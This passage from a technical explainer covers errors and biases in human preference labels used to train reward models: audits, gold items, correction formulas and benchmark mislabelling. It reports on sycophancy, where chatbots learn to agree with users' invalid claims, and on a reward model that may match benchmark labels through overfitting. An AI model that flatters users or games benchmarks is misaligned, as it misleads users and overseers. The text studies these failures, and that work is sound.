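| "Gold." | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short answer has the highest Borda count, and the fitted model scores it about 0.31 above the long one, predicting that 58% of raters prefer the short answer when only 40% do. Without the one-word reply, which no one ranks first, the long answer would win, scoring 0.41 higher than the short one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

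The short answer may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer never chose this rule for settling disagreements, and the result depends on which other responses happen to be in the dataset.

Comparisons also omit how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises college applicants, most of them from wealthier families who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of applicants and raises it by twenty points for the other 20%. The average gain is 3.2 points, yet the response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. A Bradley-Terry model does recover it if hidden context adds independent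 noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response, but that condition fails here because the grant information affects the two groups in opposite ways.

To detect hidden context, they trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, and measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained. They used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. In one version of their model, the text explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. This drop revealed the conflicting instructions, even though the model had no information about which instruction each label followed.

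The conflict also affected safety. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the unsafe response higher for 25% of prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. Scoring each response by the low end of its predicted range reduced the rate to 13% in the better of two versions, and this method doesn't require knowing what causes the spread.

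## Gold items and expert audits of crowdsourced labels

Repeated labels show how much raters' judgments vary, but determining which response should have been preferred requires an outside standard. A gold item is a pair whose correct label the developer already knows, because experts settled it or because it depends on a checkable fact. Developers mix gold items with ordinary pairs to test raters as they work. They also run audits, in which experts relabel a sample of a finished dataset.

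### Attention checks and hard gold items

The simplest gold item is an attention check, a pair with an obvious answer, such as a sensible reply next to gibberish. A rater who clicks at random passes one check half the time and five in a row only 3% of the time. Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that rankings on an open leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, where site visitors vote on pairs of responses, could become unreliable if only 10% of votes were poor quality.

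An attentive rater with a bias will usually pass gold items that pair a sensible reply with gibberish, since even someone who prefers longer responses will pick the sensible one. To detect the bias, the developer needs gold items with a tempting wrong answer, like the earlier pair in which one response uses the Sieve of Eratosthenes for the wrong problem. Testing for a length bias requires pairs in which the shorter response is better and similar pairs in which the longer one is better. If raters mislabel far more of the pairs in which the shorter response is better, length predicts their errors.

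Gold items that the developer chose for their difficulty overstate the dataset's error rate. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are hard, and raters mislabel half of those and 10% of the others. The overall error rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%, but an estimate from hard gold items alone would be about 50%.

Gold sets can also be too easy. People who checked pairs for *RewardBench* (2024), a test set for reward models, were told not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, but they often rejected pairs in which both responses were wrong. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which covers images as well as text, the researchers paid experts $250 an hour and told them to focus on major errors and omissions. Gold labels made this way are more dependable, but they reveal little about how a crowd handles small differences in quality.

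### How to run an audit

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 pairs with one crowd label each. The auditor first draws 200 pairs at random. Choosing pairs that look suspicious would turn up more errors but would not give an error rate for the rest.

She then hides the original label and any AI verdict, and shuffles the order of the responses. Lu and colleagues took these precautions when they had annotators recheck their benchmark. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts label passages on which AI models disagree, without seeing the models' predictions, and must give a written reason for each label. By contrast, annotators for *RoboReward* (2026), a set of scored robot videos, saw the existing score and an AI model's explanation of it before accepting or rejecting the score. An unsure annotator can easily accept a score that comes with an explanation, so this design probably finds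 fewer errors than a blind one.

Several experts judge each pair separately, with "tie" and "both bad" among the options. They then discuss the pairs they disagree on and either settle on a label or record that there is no single right answer. The auditor keeps the labels from before the discussion as evidence of how often the experts err. Discussion won't resolve every dispute. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes mental health experts who disagreed about AI responses because they held different clinical philosophies. Requiring a single label in such a case would hide the choice of which judgement the labels are meant to capture.

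If the experts contradict 50 of the 200 crowd labels, the disagreement rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 31%. Auditing four times as many pairs would halve the width of the interval. Pairs that the experts call ties belong in a separate count, because neither choice was wrong.

The last step is to test whether the errors cluster. Suppose the experts preferred the longer response in 100 of the 200 pairs, and the crowd mislabelled 10 of these and 40 of the other 100. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Grouping the pairs by their overall length could miss this pattern completely. The auditor can make similar comparisons between topics, screen positions and raters. Among twenty comparisons, about one will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so she should confirm any pattern on a fresh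 sample. Comparing individual raters takes a much larger audit, because if 40 people produced the 200 labels, there are an average of only five labels per person.

Lu and colleagues' recheck shows how clustered errors can point to a systematic cause. Each item paired a situation in which a chatbot should apply a user's stored preference with one in which it should not. Two annotators confirmed the original labels on 180 of 200 pairs and reversed them on 16. All 16 reversals were among the 107 pairs in which the researchers had revised situations before the recheck, and the annotators confirmed every label on the 93 unchanged pairs. The reversals therefore probably came from the revisions, or from whatever had made those pairs need revising, and not from random slips.

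### Correcting for the experts' own mistakes

Experts make mistakes too, and each one can look like a crowd error. Let c be the crowd's error rate, g the experts' and d the rate at which they disagree. With only two possible labels, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent,

d = c(1 − g) + g(1 − c) = c + g − 2cg

c = (d − g) / (1 − 2g)

With 30% disagreement and a 10% expert error rate, the crowd's error rate is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. The result depends heavily on g, as the table shows for an audit of 200 pairs with 30% disagreement. The margins are calculated as if g were known exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger.

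| Expert error rate | Estimated crowd error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | ±6 points |
| 10% | 25% | ±8 points |
| 20% | 17% | ±11 points |
| 30% | 0% | ±16 points |

The experts' separate labels give a rough estimate of g. Two experts who each err independently on 10% of pairs disagree on 18% of them. A majority of three such experts is wrong only 2.8% of the time, so the correction should use the final label's error rate, not a single expert's.

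The formula is a special case of the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its general form, which for an audit becomes

c = (d + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the chance that the experts contradict a wrong crowd label, and specificity is the chance that they confirm a correct one. The two can differ because pairs that the crowd mislabels are often harder for experts too. Suppose the crowd is wrong on 25% of pairs, and the experts have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. The experts still err on 10% of pairs overall, but disagreement falls to 22.5%. The general formula recovers the true 25%, but the simple one gives 16%. To measure sensitivity and specificity, the auditor must test the experts on pairs with independently known answers.

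*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when an AI judge stands in for people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the correction indiscriminately, because the variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of the denominator. The estimate is therefore almost useless when the experts are right only slightly more often than chance.

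Independence is the more serious problem. In general,

d = c + g − 2 × (share of pairs on which both are wrong)

The table keeps the crowd's true error rate at 25% and the experts' at 10%, and changes only how often they are wrong together.

| Both wrong | Observed disagreement | Corrected estimate of crowd error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 31% |
| 2.5% (independent errors) | 30% | 25% |
| 10% (experts err only where the crowd does) | 15% | 6% |

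In the bottom row, the correction worsens an estimate that was already too low. This could happen if, for example, experts and crowdworkers both trusted a confident tone. The disagreement rate would not reveal this shared bias, and hiring more experts with the same leaning would not help. Using items with checkable facts would help, because the auditor can establish the right answer without relying on anyone's preference.

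### Several crowd labels on each gold item

With one crowd label per pair, even a perfect audit would find the same error rate in the scattered, mixed and fixed datasets. Collecting several independent crowd labels on each gold item separates them. If b is the share of gold items on which both of two crowd labels are wrong, then

Var[e(x)] = b − c²

This is the systematic part of the error that is predictable from the pair itself. When errors are equally likely on every pair, both labels are wrong on a fraction c² of the pairs, and the difference is zero.

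| | Scattered | Mixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label is wrong | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two labels are both wrong | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Systematic share of the uncertainty | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| At least seven of nine labels are wrong | 0.1% | 10% | 25% |

With two labels per item, an auditor can estimate the systematic share across a dataset but can't identify which pairs mislead the crowd. To find those pairs, she looks for gold items on which a large majority of raters chose the wrong response. With nine labels on each of 200 items, she would expect about 20 such items in the mixed dataset and almost none in the scattered one. She can then read these items for a common feature and test whether it predicts errors on new pairs. The 1,800 crowd labels would cost $900 at the 50 cents a label assumed earlier, not counting the experts' pay.

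A narrow majority against a gold label is weaker evidence of bias, because random error alone sometimes makes a majority of three wrong. To indicate bias, majorities must contradict more gold labels than random error alone would produce.

Wrong gold labels can also look like shared bias. If the experts mislabelled a random 10% of the scattered dataset, at least seven of nine crowd labels would contradict the gold label on about 6% of items, up from 0.1%. The auditor should therefore send strongly contradicted items back to experts, ideally new ones, before concluding that the crowd was wrong.

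### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

MultiPref comes close to this design, because two crowdworkers and two experts labelled every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs.

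Random error alone can lead two crowdworkers to agree on one response and two experts to agree on the other, so this pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Suppose there are no ties, and each label has an independent chance of being wrong, 25% for crowdworkers and 10% for experts. Among the pairs on which both groups are unanimous, they would pick opposite winners 11% of the time. Establishing that the crowdworkers share a bias would require more labels per pair.

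The experts' labels are also far from a settled standard, since the experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs, again counting ties. On most of the dataset, the groups' verdicts therefore depend partly on the rule for breaking splits. Across the rules that Jha tried, the share of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. On MT-Bench, Jha compared the benchmark's own authors with recruited experts and found opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons. These two well-informed groups picked opposite winners about as often as the experts and crowdworkers did in MultiPref, although the tasks were different.

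If near-ties caused most of the disagreement, the groups should disagree more often when the two responses come from evenly matched models. Jha found that their labels differed about equally often, on 48% of comparisons between the most evenly matched models and 51% between the least evenly matched. This is only an indirect test, since a strong model can write a weak response to a particular prompt.

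The reversals mostly cancelled out in the averages. Expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, but switching between them typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points. In Jha's calculation, shifts of this size would change the order on a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time.

Jha measured how often the groups reversed each other, but not whether the crowd favoured a particular kind of response. All three AI judges in the study agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. If the experts are the target, an audit that replaced them with such a judge would tend to miss some of the crowd's errors. The cause is unknown. Jha first suspected noise in the labels, but withdrew this explanation because the effect was smaller for the more consistent judges.

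### Two audits of Anthropic's data

Outside auditors have examined Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset at least twice, to answer different questions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It banned a few for very poor work but did not filter workers by how often they agreed. An auditor who disagrees with a label may therefore be applying a different standard from the crowdworker's.

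In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew 80 random pairs from each half of the dataset. Three members of their laboratory relabelled all 160 pairs, and the majority choice became the new label. For 25% of pairs, the majority preferred the response that the crowdworker had rejected, and for another 25% it judged both responses bad. All three annotators chose different options on fewer than 5% of pairs. Among the pairs where the majority preferred one response, its choice contradicted the original label at least a third of the time.

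In one case, a user planning a date says that board games are a great idea and asks for other suggestions. The label looks like a plain mistake, because the chosen response keeps discussing board games while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

The 25% figure has a sampling interval of roughly 18% to 32%. It also gives the two halves equal weight, although the helpful half makes up about 73% of the dataset. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46, so some of the contradictions could be their errors. The description of the procedure doesn't mention hiding the original label from them.

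Yeh and colleagues then coded the probable reasons for unreliable labels. They argue that crowdworkers have to choose arbitrarily when both responses are harmful or wrong and the form has no "both bad" option. Such choices would be random noise, which a retest could confirm. The category for human mistakes is less certain because it includes pairs that annotators left without notes, usually when the mistake seemed obvious. The researchers counted reversed labels and suggested causes, but they did not test whether the errors favoured longer, more confident or otherwise recognisable responses.

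The other audit is much larger but does not measure label error. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 responses that crowdworkers had picked as the less harmful of two. One of the researchers sorted each response by its own merits:

| Response picked as less harmful | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
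| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful | 43.7% |

A harmful response can still be the correct choice if the alternative was worse, so the 43.7% is not an error rate. The audit describes what the winning responses had in common, which a language model can learn from correct labels as well as wrong ones. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 large, on the whole dataset, the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% when they trained it on the helpful half alone. They attribute the increase to the many winning responses in which the chatbot had failed to understand.

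### Human verification in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* tested how the amount of help given to expert annotators affects reward models trained on the pairs they check. The same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 points across the test benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
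|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also notes on the task and what a good response needs | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, under a strict protocol | 3.2 points |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before checking, so the smallest gain may not be real. The largest gain suggests that some errors came from missing information. The full protocol required annotators to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run code, though they still made the final judgement. An invented citation can mislead any annotator who has no way to look it up, so such errors would recur with new annotators under the same conditions. Missing information is a plausible but untested explanation, because the experiment measured the trained models and not how often, or in which direction, the labels were wrong.

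The researchers also recovered discarded pairs by reversing their labels. Adding these to the training data raised the average score of their best model from 85.8 to 88.6. The gain is evidence that many of the discarded labels were wrong, but not that the errors were systematic. Checking would catch randomly flipped labels just as well, and reversing them would also help.

### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

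These gains were measured on benchmarks, which are large sets of gold items with errors of their own. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 AI models on seven benchmarks and flagged 874 items on which stronger models seemed less likely to match the official label. Using several strong models' judgements, GPT-5.4 classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or lacking a single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. The researchers also inspected the most suspicious items by hand.

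The flags were concentrated in certain parts of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark and subset | Flagged |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 21% |
| RM-Bench, normal chat | 13% |
| RewardBench, chat | 13% |
| RM-Bench, hard maths | 3% |

Much of this pattern comes from how developers built the items. To make some pairs harder, RM-Bench matches a short correct response with a detailed one that has an added error. It always labels the short response as better, even when that response leaves out so much that the flawed one is more useful. Other errors came from older benchmarks whose labels the developers had copied without rechecking. Land and Bikel identified recurring causes that predict where errors occur, but they did not count the errors from each cause.

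Shared bias is a concern here because AI models produced both the flags and most of the checks. If strong models favour detailed answers, they will wrongly flag short ones, and GPT-5.4 may agree with them. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share.

They also found that one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference tasks, compared with 38% for similar reward models. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks or tuned it too closely to them. Either way, some of its high score could come from matching wrong labels.

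Most smaller checks report only an agreement rate. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) checked labels on the steps AI agents take when using software tools. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) rechecked RewardBench. Surge AI, a company that recruits expert annotators, reviewed votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had people check AI-made labels on grammar corrections.

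| Check | Sample | Agreement with the original labels | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolPRMBench* | 100 labels | 96% | Not measured |
| *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* | 50 items | 98% | Not measured |
| Surge AI | 500 votes | 48% | Two examples only |
| *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* | 100 pairs | 77% if AI judges were unanimous, 58% if split | Measured for rewriting |

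Three doctoral students upheld 49 of 50 labels (98%) on RewardBench items that the researchers' ten best reward models most often got wrong. This is surprising because Land and Bikel would expect mislabelling among such items. With a sample this small, the error rate among them could still be as high as about 11%. Many could also be correctly labelled but deliberately tricky, since parts of RewardBench are adversarial.

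Surge AI's figure deserves less weight because the company has a commercial interest in expert annotation and doesn't explain how it chose the votes, whether its reviewers saw the original result, or how they settled disagreements. In one of its examples, a voter preferred a response claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Voters can therefore reward a false answer, but two chosen examples can't show how often they do.

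The grammar study did measure the direction of the AI judges' errors. On pairs comparing a rewritten sentence with a more conservative correction, people preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time and the judges preferred it 66.7% of the time. This comparison covers at most 50 pairs, because the four annotators reached a consensus on only half of the sample. Still, it suggests that the judges' errors leaned against rewriting, which an agreement rate alone would not have shown.

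### Translators and crowdworkers

A study of machine translation gives an older and clearer example of a directional difference between experts and a crowd. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had both groups score human and machine translations from WMT 2020, an annual translation competition. Crowdworkers and professional translators used the same scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked every error in the text and rated its severity. For ten translations from Chinese into English, the rankings included:

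| Translation | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Human B | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP (machine) | 1st | 7th | 7th |

Each score averages ratings of 2,000 passages, so random errors should mostly cancel. But the crowd's averages were all within 0.3 points of one another, so chance may explain some of the smaller changes in order. Two groups of professionals using different methods agreed, which makes it less likely that the expert ranking reflects one panel's taste.

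In the competition's evaluation, a different crowd ranked Human B last of the nine translations it scored. The organisers had already removed ratings from people they considered unreliable, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the result. That crowd judged translations against a reference version, so it may have marked down good translations that were worded differently. But the crowd in Freitag and colleagues' test worked from the source text and also ranked Human B much lower than the professionals did.

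## Biases predictable from the responses and the labelling conditions

An audit can show that a crowd errs in a consistent direction. To predict which new labels will be wrong, a developer also has to know what influences raters, such as the length or tone of a response or the conditions they work under. A feature that predicts which response a rater will choose doesn't necessarily predict errors, because raters may have good reason to favour it.

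### Predicting labels and predicting errors

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 response pairs from a dataset used to train several reward models. When only one response was a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. They may have favoured lists regardless of content, or the lists may have been better answers.

The same problem arises with length. Suppose the longer response is really better in a share L of pairs. Raters mislabel a share ε_L of those pairs, and a share ε_S of the pairs in which the shorter response is better. Then

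share of labels choosing the longer response = L(1 − ε_L) + (1 − L)ε_S

Counting labels gives only the left-hand side of the equation, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. In each of these four invented datasets, the longer response wins 65% of the time.

| | No errors | Random errors | Bias towards length | Bias against length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is really better | 65% | 75% | 50% | 80% |
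| Mislabelled when the longer is better | 0% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Mislabelled when the shorter is better | 0% | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| Raters choose the longer response | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Wrong labels | 0% | 20% | 25% | 17% |

A regression of labels on length would give the same result for all four, so it could not distinguish raters who never err from raters swayed by length, or even show that the raters in the last column are biased against longer responses.

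Software that finds predictive features automatically has the same limitation. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that converts the numerical representation of a text into a short list of active features, and selected the features that best predict the labels. One feature in *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, is "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that a small number of features accounted for most of the predictable signal in the labels across seven datasets, but this result does not show how much of that signal is error.

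The method also separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. For example, if both responses to every prompt are lists, we cannot tell from the labels whether raters like lists.

Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples produced safety gains of 37% without reducing general performance. The relabelling treats a vote for toxic content as an error, which is reasonable if the target judgement includes safety, but the same vote may be correct if the target is the voter's own settled preference.

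### Three ways to test for a bias

The most direct test is to compare error rates on gold items, as described earlier. It works if the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the feature. In the earlier audit example, the crowd's error rate was 30 percentage points higher when the shorter response was better. If the experts had made half of the crowd's mistakes and no others, the apparent difference would have been only 19 points.

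A researcher can also edit a response so that only one feature changes, and ask raters to compare the two versions. If the edit makes the response neither better nor worse, careful raters should choose each version equally often or call a tie, so any lean towards one version is an effect of the feature. The test assumes that nothing else changed and that the edit was neutral by the target judgement. The second assumption is hard to meet for length, because extra words add either information, which may improve the response, or padding, which may make it worse.

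The third approach is a regression that holds quality fixed:

log-odds of choosing A = a × (difference in quality) + b × (difference in length)

If b is positive, raters favour the longer of two equally good responses. This assumes that the quality scores capture everything the target judgement values, and capture it accurately. Suppose raters report how strongly they prefer a response, and their reports exactly match the true difference in quality. Length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, but the raters ignore it. With every variable in standard units, a linear regression gives these weights:

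| How the regression accounts for quality | Apparent weight on length |
|---|---|
| It leaves quality out | 0.50 |
| It uses a quality score that is half noise | 0.29 |
| It uses a perfect quality score | 0.00 |

The noisy score removes less than half of the false effect. Quality scores can also hide a real bias if the raters who gave them share it. If people who like long responses also score them as more accurate, holding accuracy scores fixed removes part of the length bias from the result.

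### Confident tone and missed factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found this kind of contamination in an early study with expert labels, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained various kinds of error. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 responses themselves, about 60 in each style. The table gives the share of responses in which each group of annotators found a factual error, excluding refusals.

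| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious responses, where the researchers found the fewest. These responses tended to be shorter, which may explain why they contained fewer errors. The authoritative responses apparently contained more errors, but crowdworkers found hardly any of them.

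The researchers' rate exceeded the crowd's by 22 points for authoritative responses and by 5 points for cautious ones. These gaps differ by 17 points, with a standard error of roughly 8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the possibility is not negligible. The gap for authoritative responses was only 6 points larger than for responses written without an instruction, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

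Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and the median pay across the experiments was more than £13 an hour, which suggests they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. They may have thought a check was unnecessary when a response sounded confident.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed people a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Being off topic didn't make the response's facts less accurate, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, but people still marked more factual errors in these responses. Crowd ratings therefore make poor controls in a regression, because holding the crowd's factuality marks fixed doesn't hold the actual number of factual errors fixed.

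The study measured marks on single responses, not preference labels, but its other results suggest that the bias could affect preferences. Overall quality scores had a 0.68 correlation with assertiveness, and a factual error lowered them much less than a refusal did. But the correlation doesn't predict mistakes in the scores. The researchers point out that confident responses may actually be better, or that good responses may merely seem more confident.

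### Length, lists, jargon and flattery in edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs to test five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add one of these features. Rewriting may also change other things, such as the wording, so they then had the model rewrite the new version to remove the feature. Raters compared the two rewritten versions.

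For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs and could call a tie. The majority decided the result for each pair. The table leaves out pairs where neither version won a majority. The middle column estimates how often a single rater would choose the version with the feature, assuming that this probability is the same for every pair and that nobody calls a tie.

| Feature added | Majority chose the version with the feature | Implied share of single votes |
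|---|---|---|
| List structure | About 90% | 80% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | 50% |
| Length | 33.7% | 39% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 30% |

Raters therefore tended to disfavour length and jargon, showed no clear preference about sycophancy, and strongly favoured lists. The researchers labelled the vagueness pairs themselves because many of the questions required specialist knowledge.

Jargon shows the difference between the two kinds of prediction. In the ordinary training pairs, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none, but in the edited pairs it won only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may often accompany expertise that raters value. The edits may also have made the jargon unusually noticeable, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, and different people labelled the two sets. Whatever the reason, a prediction based on the ordinary pairs would have been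 wrong about how the raters of the edited pairs react to jargon itself.

The length result is less clear. The reported agreement rate implies that all three raters made the same choice on only about 16% of the remaining length pairs, below the 25% expected if each had picked one of the two responses at random. Some raters must have called ties, and the others often disagreed, so the majority vote makes a mild preference look stronger than it was.

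The edits also sometimes changed more than length. In the paper's example, the short version lists three benefits of exercise. The long version also mentions 30 minutes of daily exercise and the hormone cortisol, so it adds information and technical language as well as words. If the additions were neutral, raters were biased against length. If they made the response worse, choosing the short version was correct, and about a third of the majority verdicts were wrong.

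Neither study supports the common belief that people prefer longer responses regardless of content. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, but longer responses may have scored higher because they were more complete. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, so a model's preference for length is also weak evidence about the people who supplied its labels.

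### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used the regression approach on the helpful half of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The researchers described how the two responses in each pair differed on a list of features and estimated how much each feature affected the labels with the others held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features.

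This became an influential explanation for sycophancy in chatbots, but the regression controls only for the features on the list. It also doesn't distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong, although a rater who rewards agreement with a correct statement is doing the job well.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and graded whether the user's claim was valid. An AI grader placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. On two sets of test cases, the grader matched human judgements of inappropriate agreement about 92% and 93% of the time.

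They applied it to Anthropic's dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
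| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was modest. Among pairs in which the responses differed on the scale, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The gap in Community Alignment is small partly because the two responses in most of its pairs were equally agreeable.

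Agreement with valid factual claims accounts for some of the preference, and those labels may well be correct. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is harder to justify. The 23.4-point gap means that the more agreeable response won at least 23.4% of these comparisons, so at least that share of the labels was wrong if the less agreeable response was always better. But the analysis doesn't control for other qualities, and an agreeable response could have been clearer or more useful. The voters were also real users, so some may have sincerely preferred agreement.

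As the user's claim became more consequential, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences between datasets partly to the labelling procedure. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves, whereas Arena users voted on their own conversations. The prompts, responses and raters also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the procedure's effect.

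A developer therefore can't use the size of a sycophancy bias in one dataset to correct another. The small negative gap for invalid moral claims in Community Alignment could also be due to chance, since the researchers included any group with more than 100 cases.

### Instructions and beliefs about the model

The same pair can receive different labels under different labelling conditions. Hosking and colleagues had some people look for specific errors before scoring a response's overall quality, while others only gave the score. Scores from people who had looked for errors were more closely correlated with nearly every type of error. The extra task changed what people rewarded, so two datasets with identical responses could have different patterns of label error.

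Raters' beliefs about the system in training may also bias their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two routes for a self-driving car. A short road beside a cliff is better for a car that drives perfectly, while a longer road away from the cliff is safer for a car that makes mistakes. A rater who overestimates the car's future ability may prefer the cliff road and help train a car that drives off the cliff.

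One study tested whether beliefs change preferences by varying what people watched before they gave labels. One group watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster and a more cautious option.

After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who watched the crash were more cautious than those who watched safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we count ties as half, a random member of the crash group was more cautious than a random member of the safe group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who watched nothing.

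The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The videos may have changed which answers people felt confident about, so the answers selected from each group may not be comparable. The comparisons had no known correct answer, so the experiment measured a change in preferences but not in errors.

The study also used driving videos instead of text, but a similar effect on chatbot labels is plausible. A rater who believes that a model often invents sources might choose a response without citations over one that has them, even when the citations are real. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a model's known limitations, but a developer would still need to test whether this makes the labels on text more accurate.

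### Changes in the rater's state

A rater's preferences may also change during a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under sustained stress may increasingly reward responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They call this a hypothesis and present a plan for testing it, but report no measured effect. Most of the evidence they cite on psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not preference labelling.

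If a share f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, and this state changes the chance of choosing a certain response by δ, the overall chance changes by f × δ. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a response that would have won 50% of its comparisons wins 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

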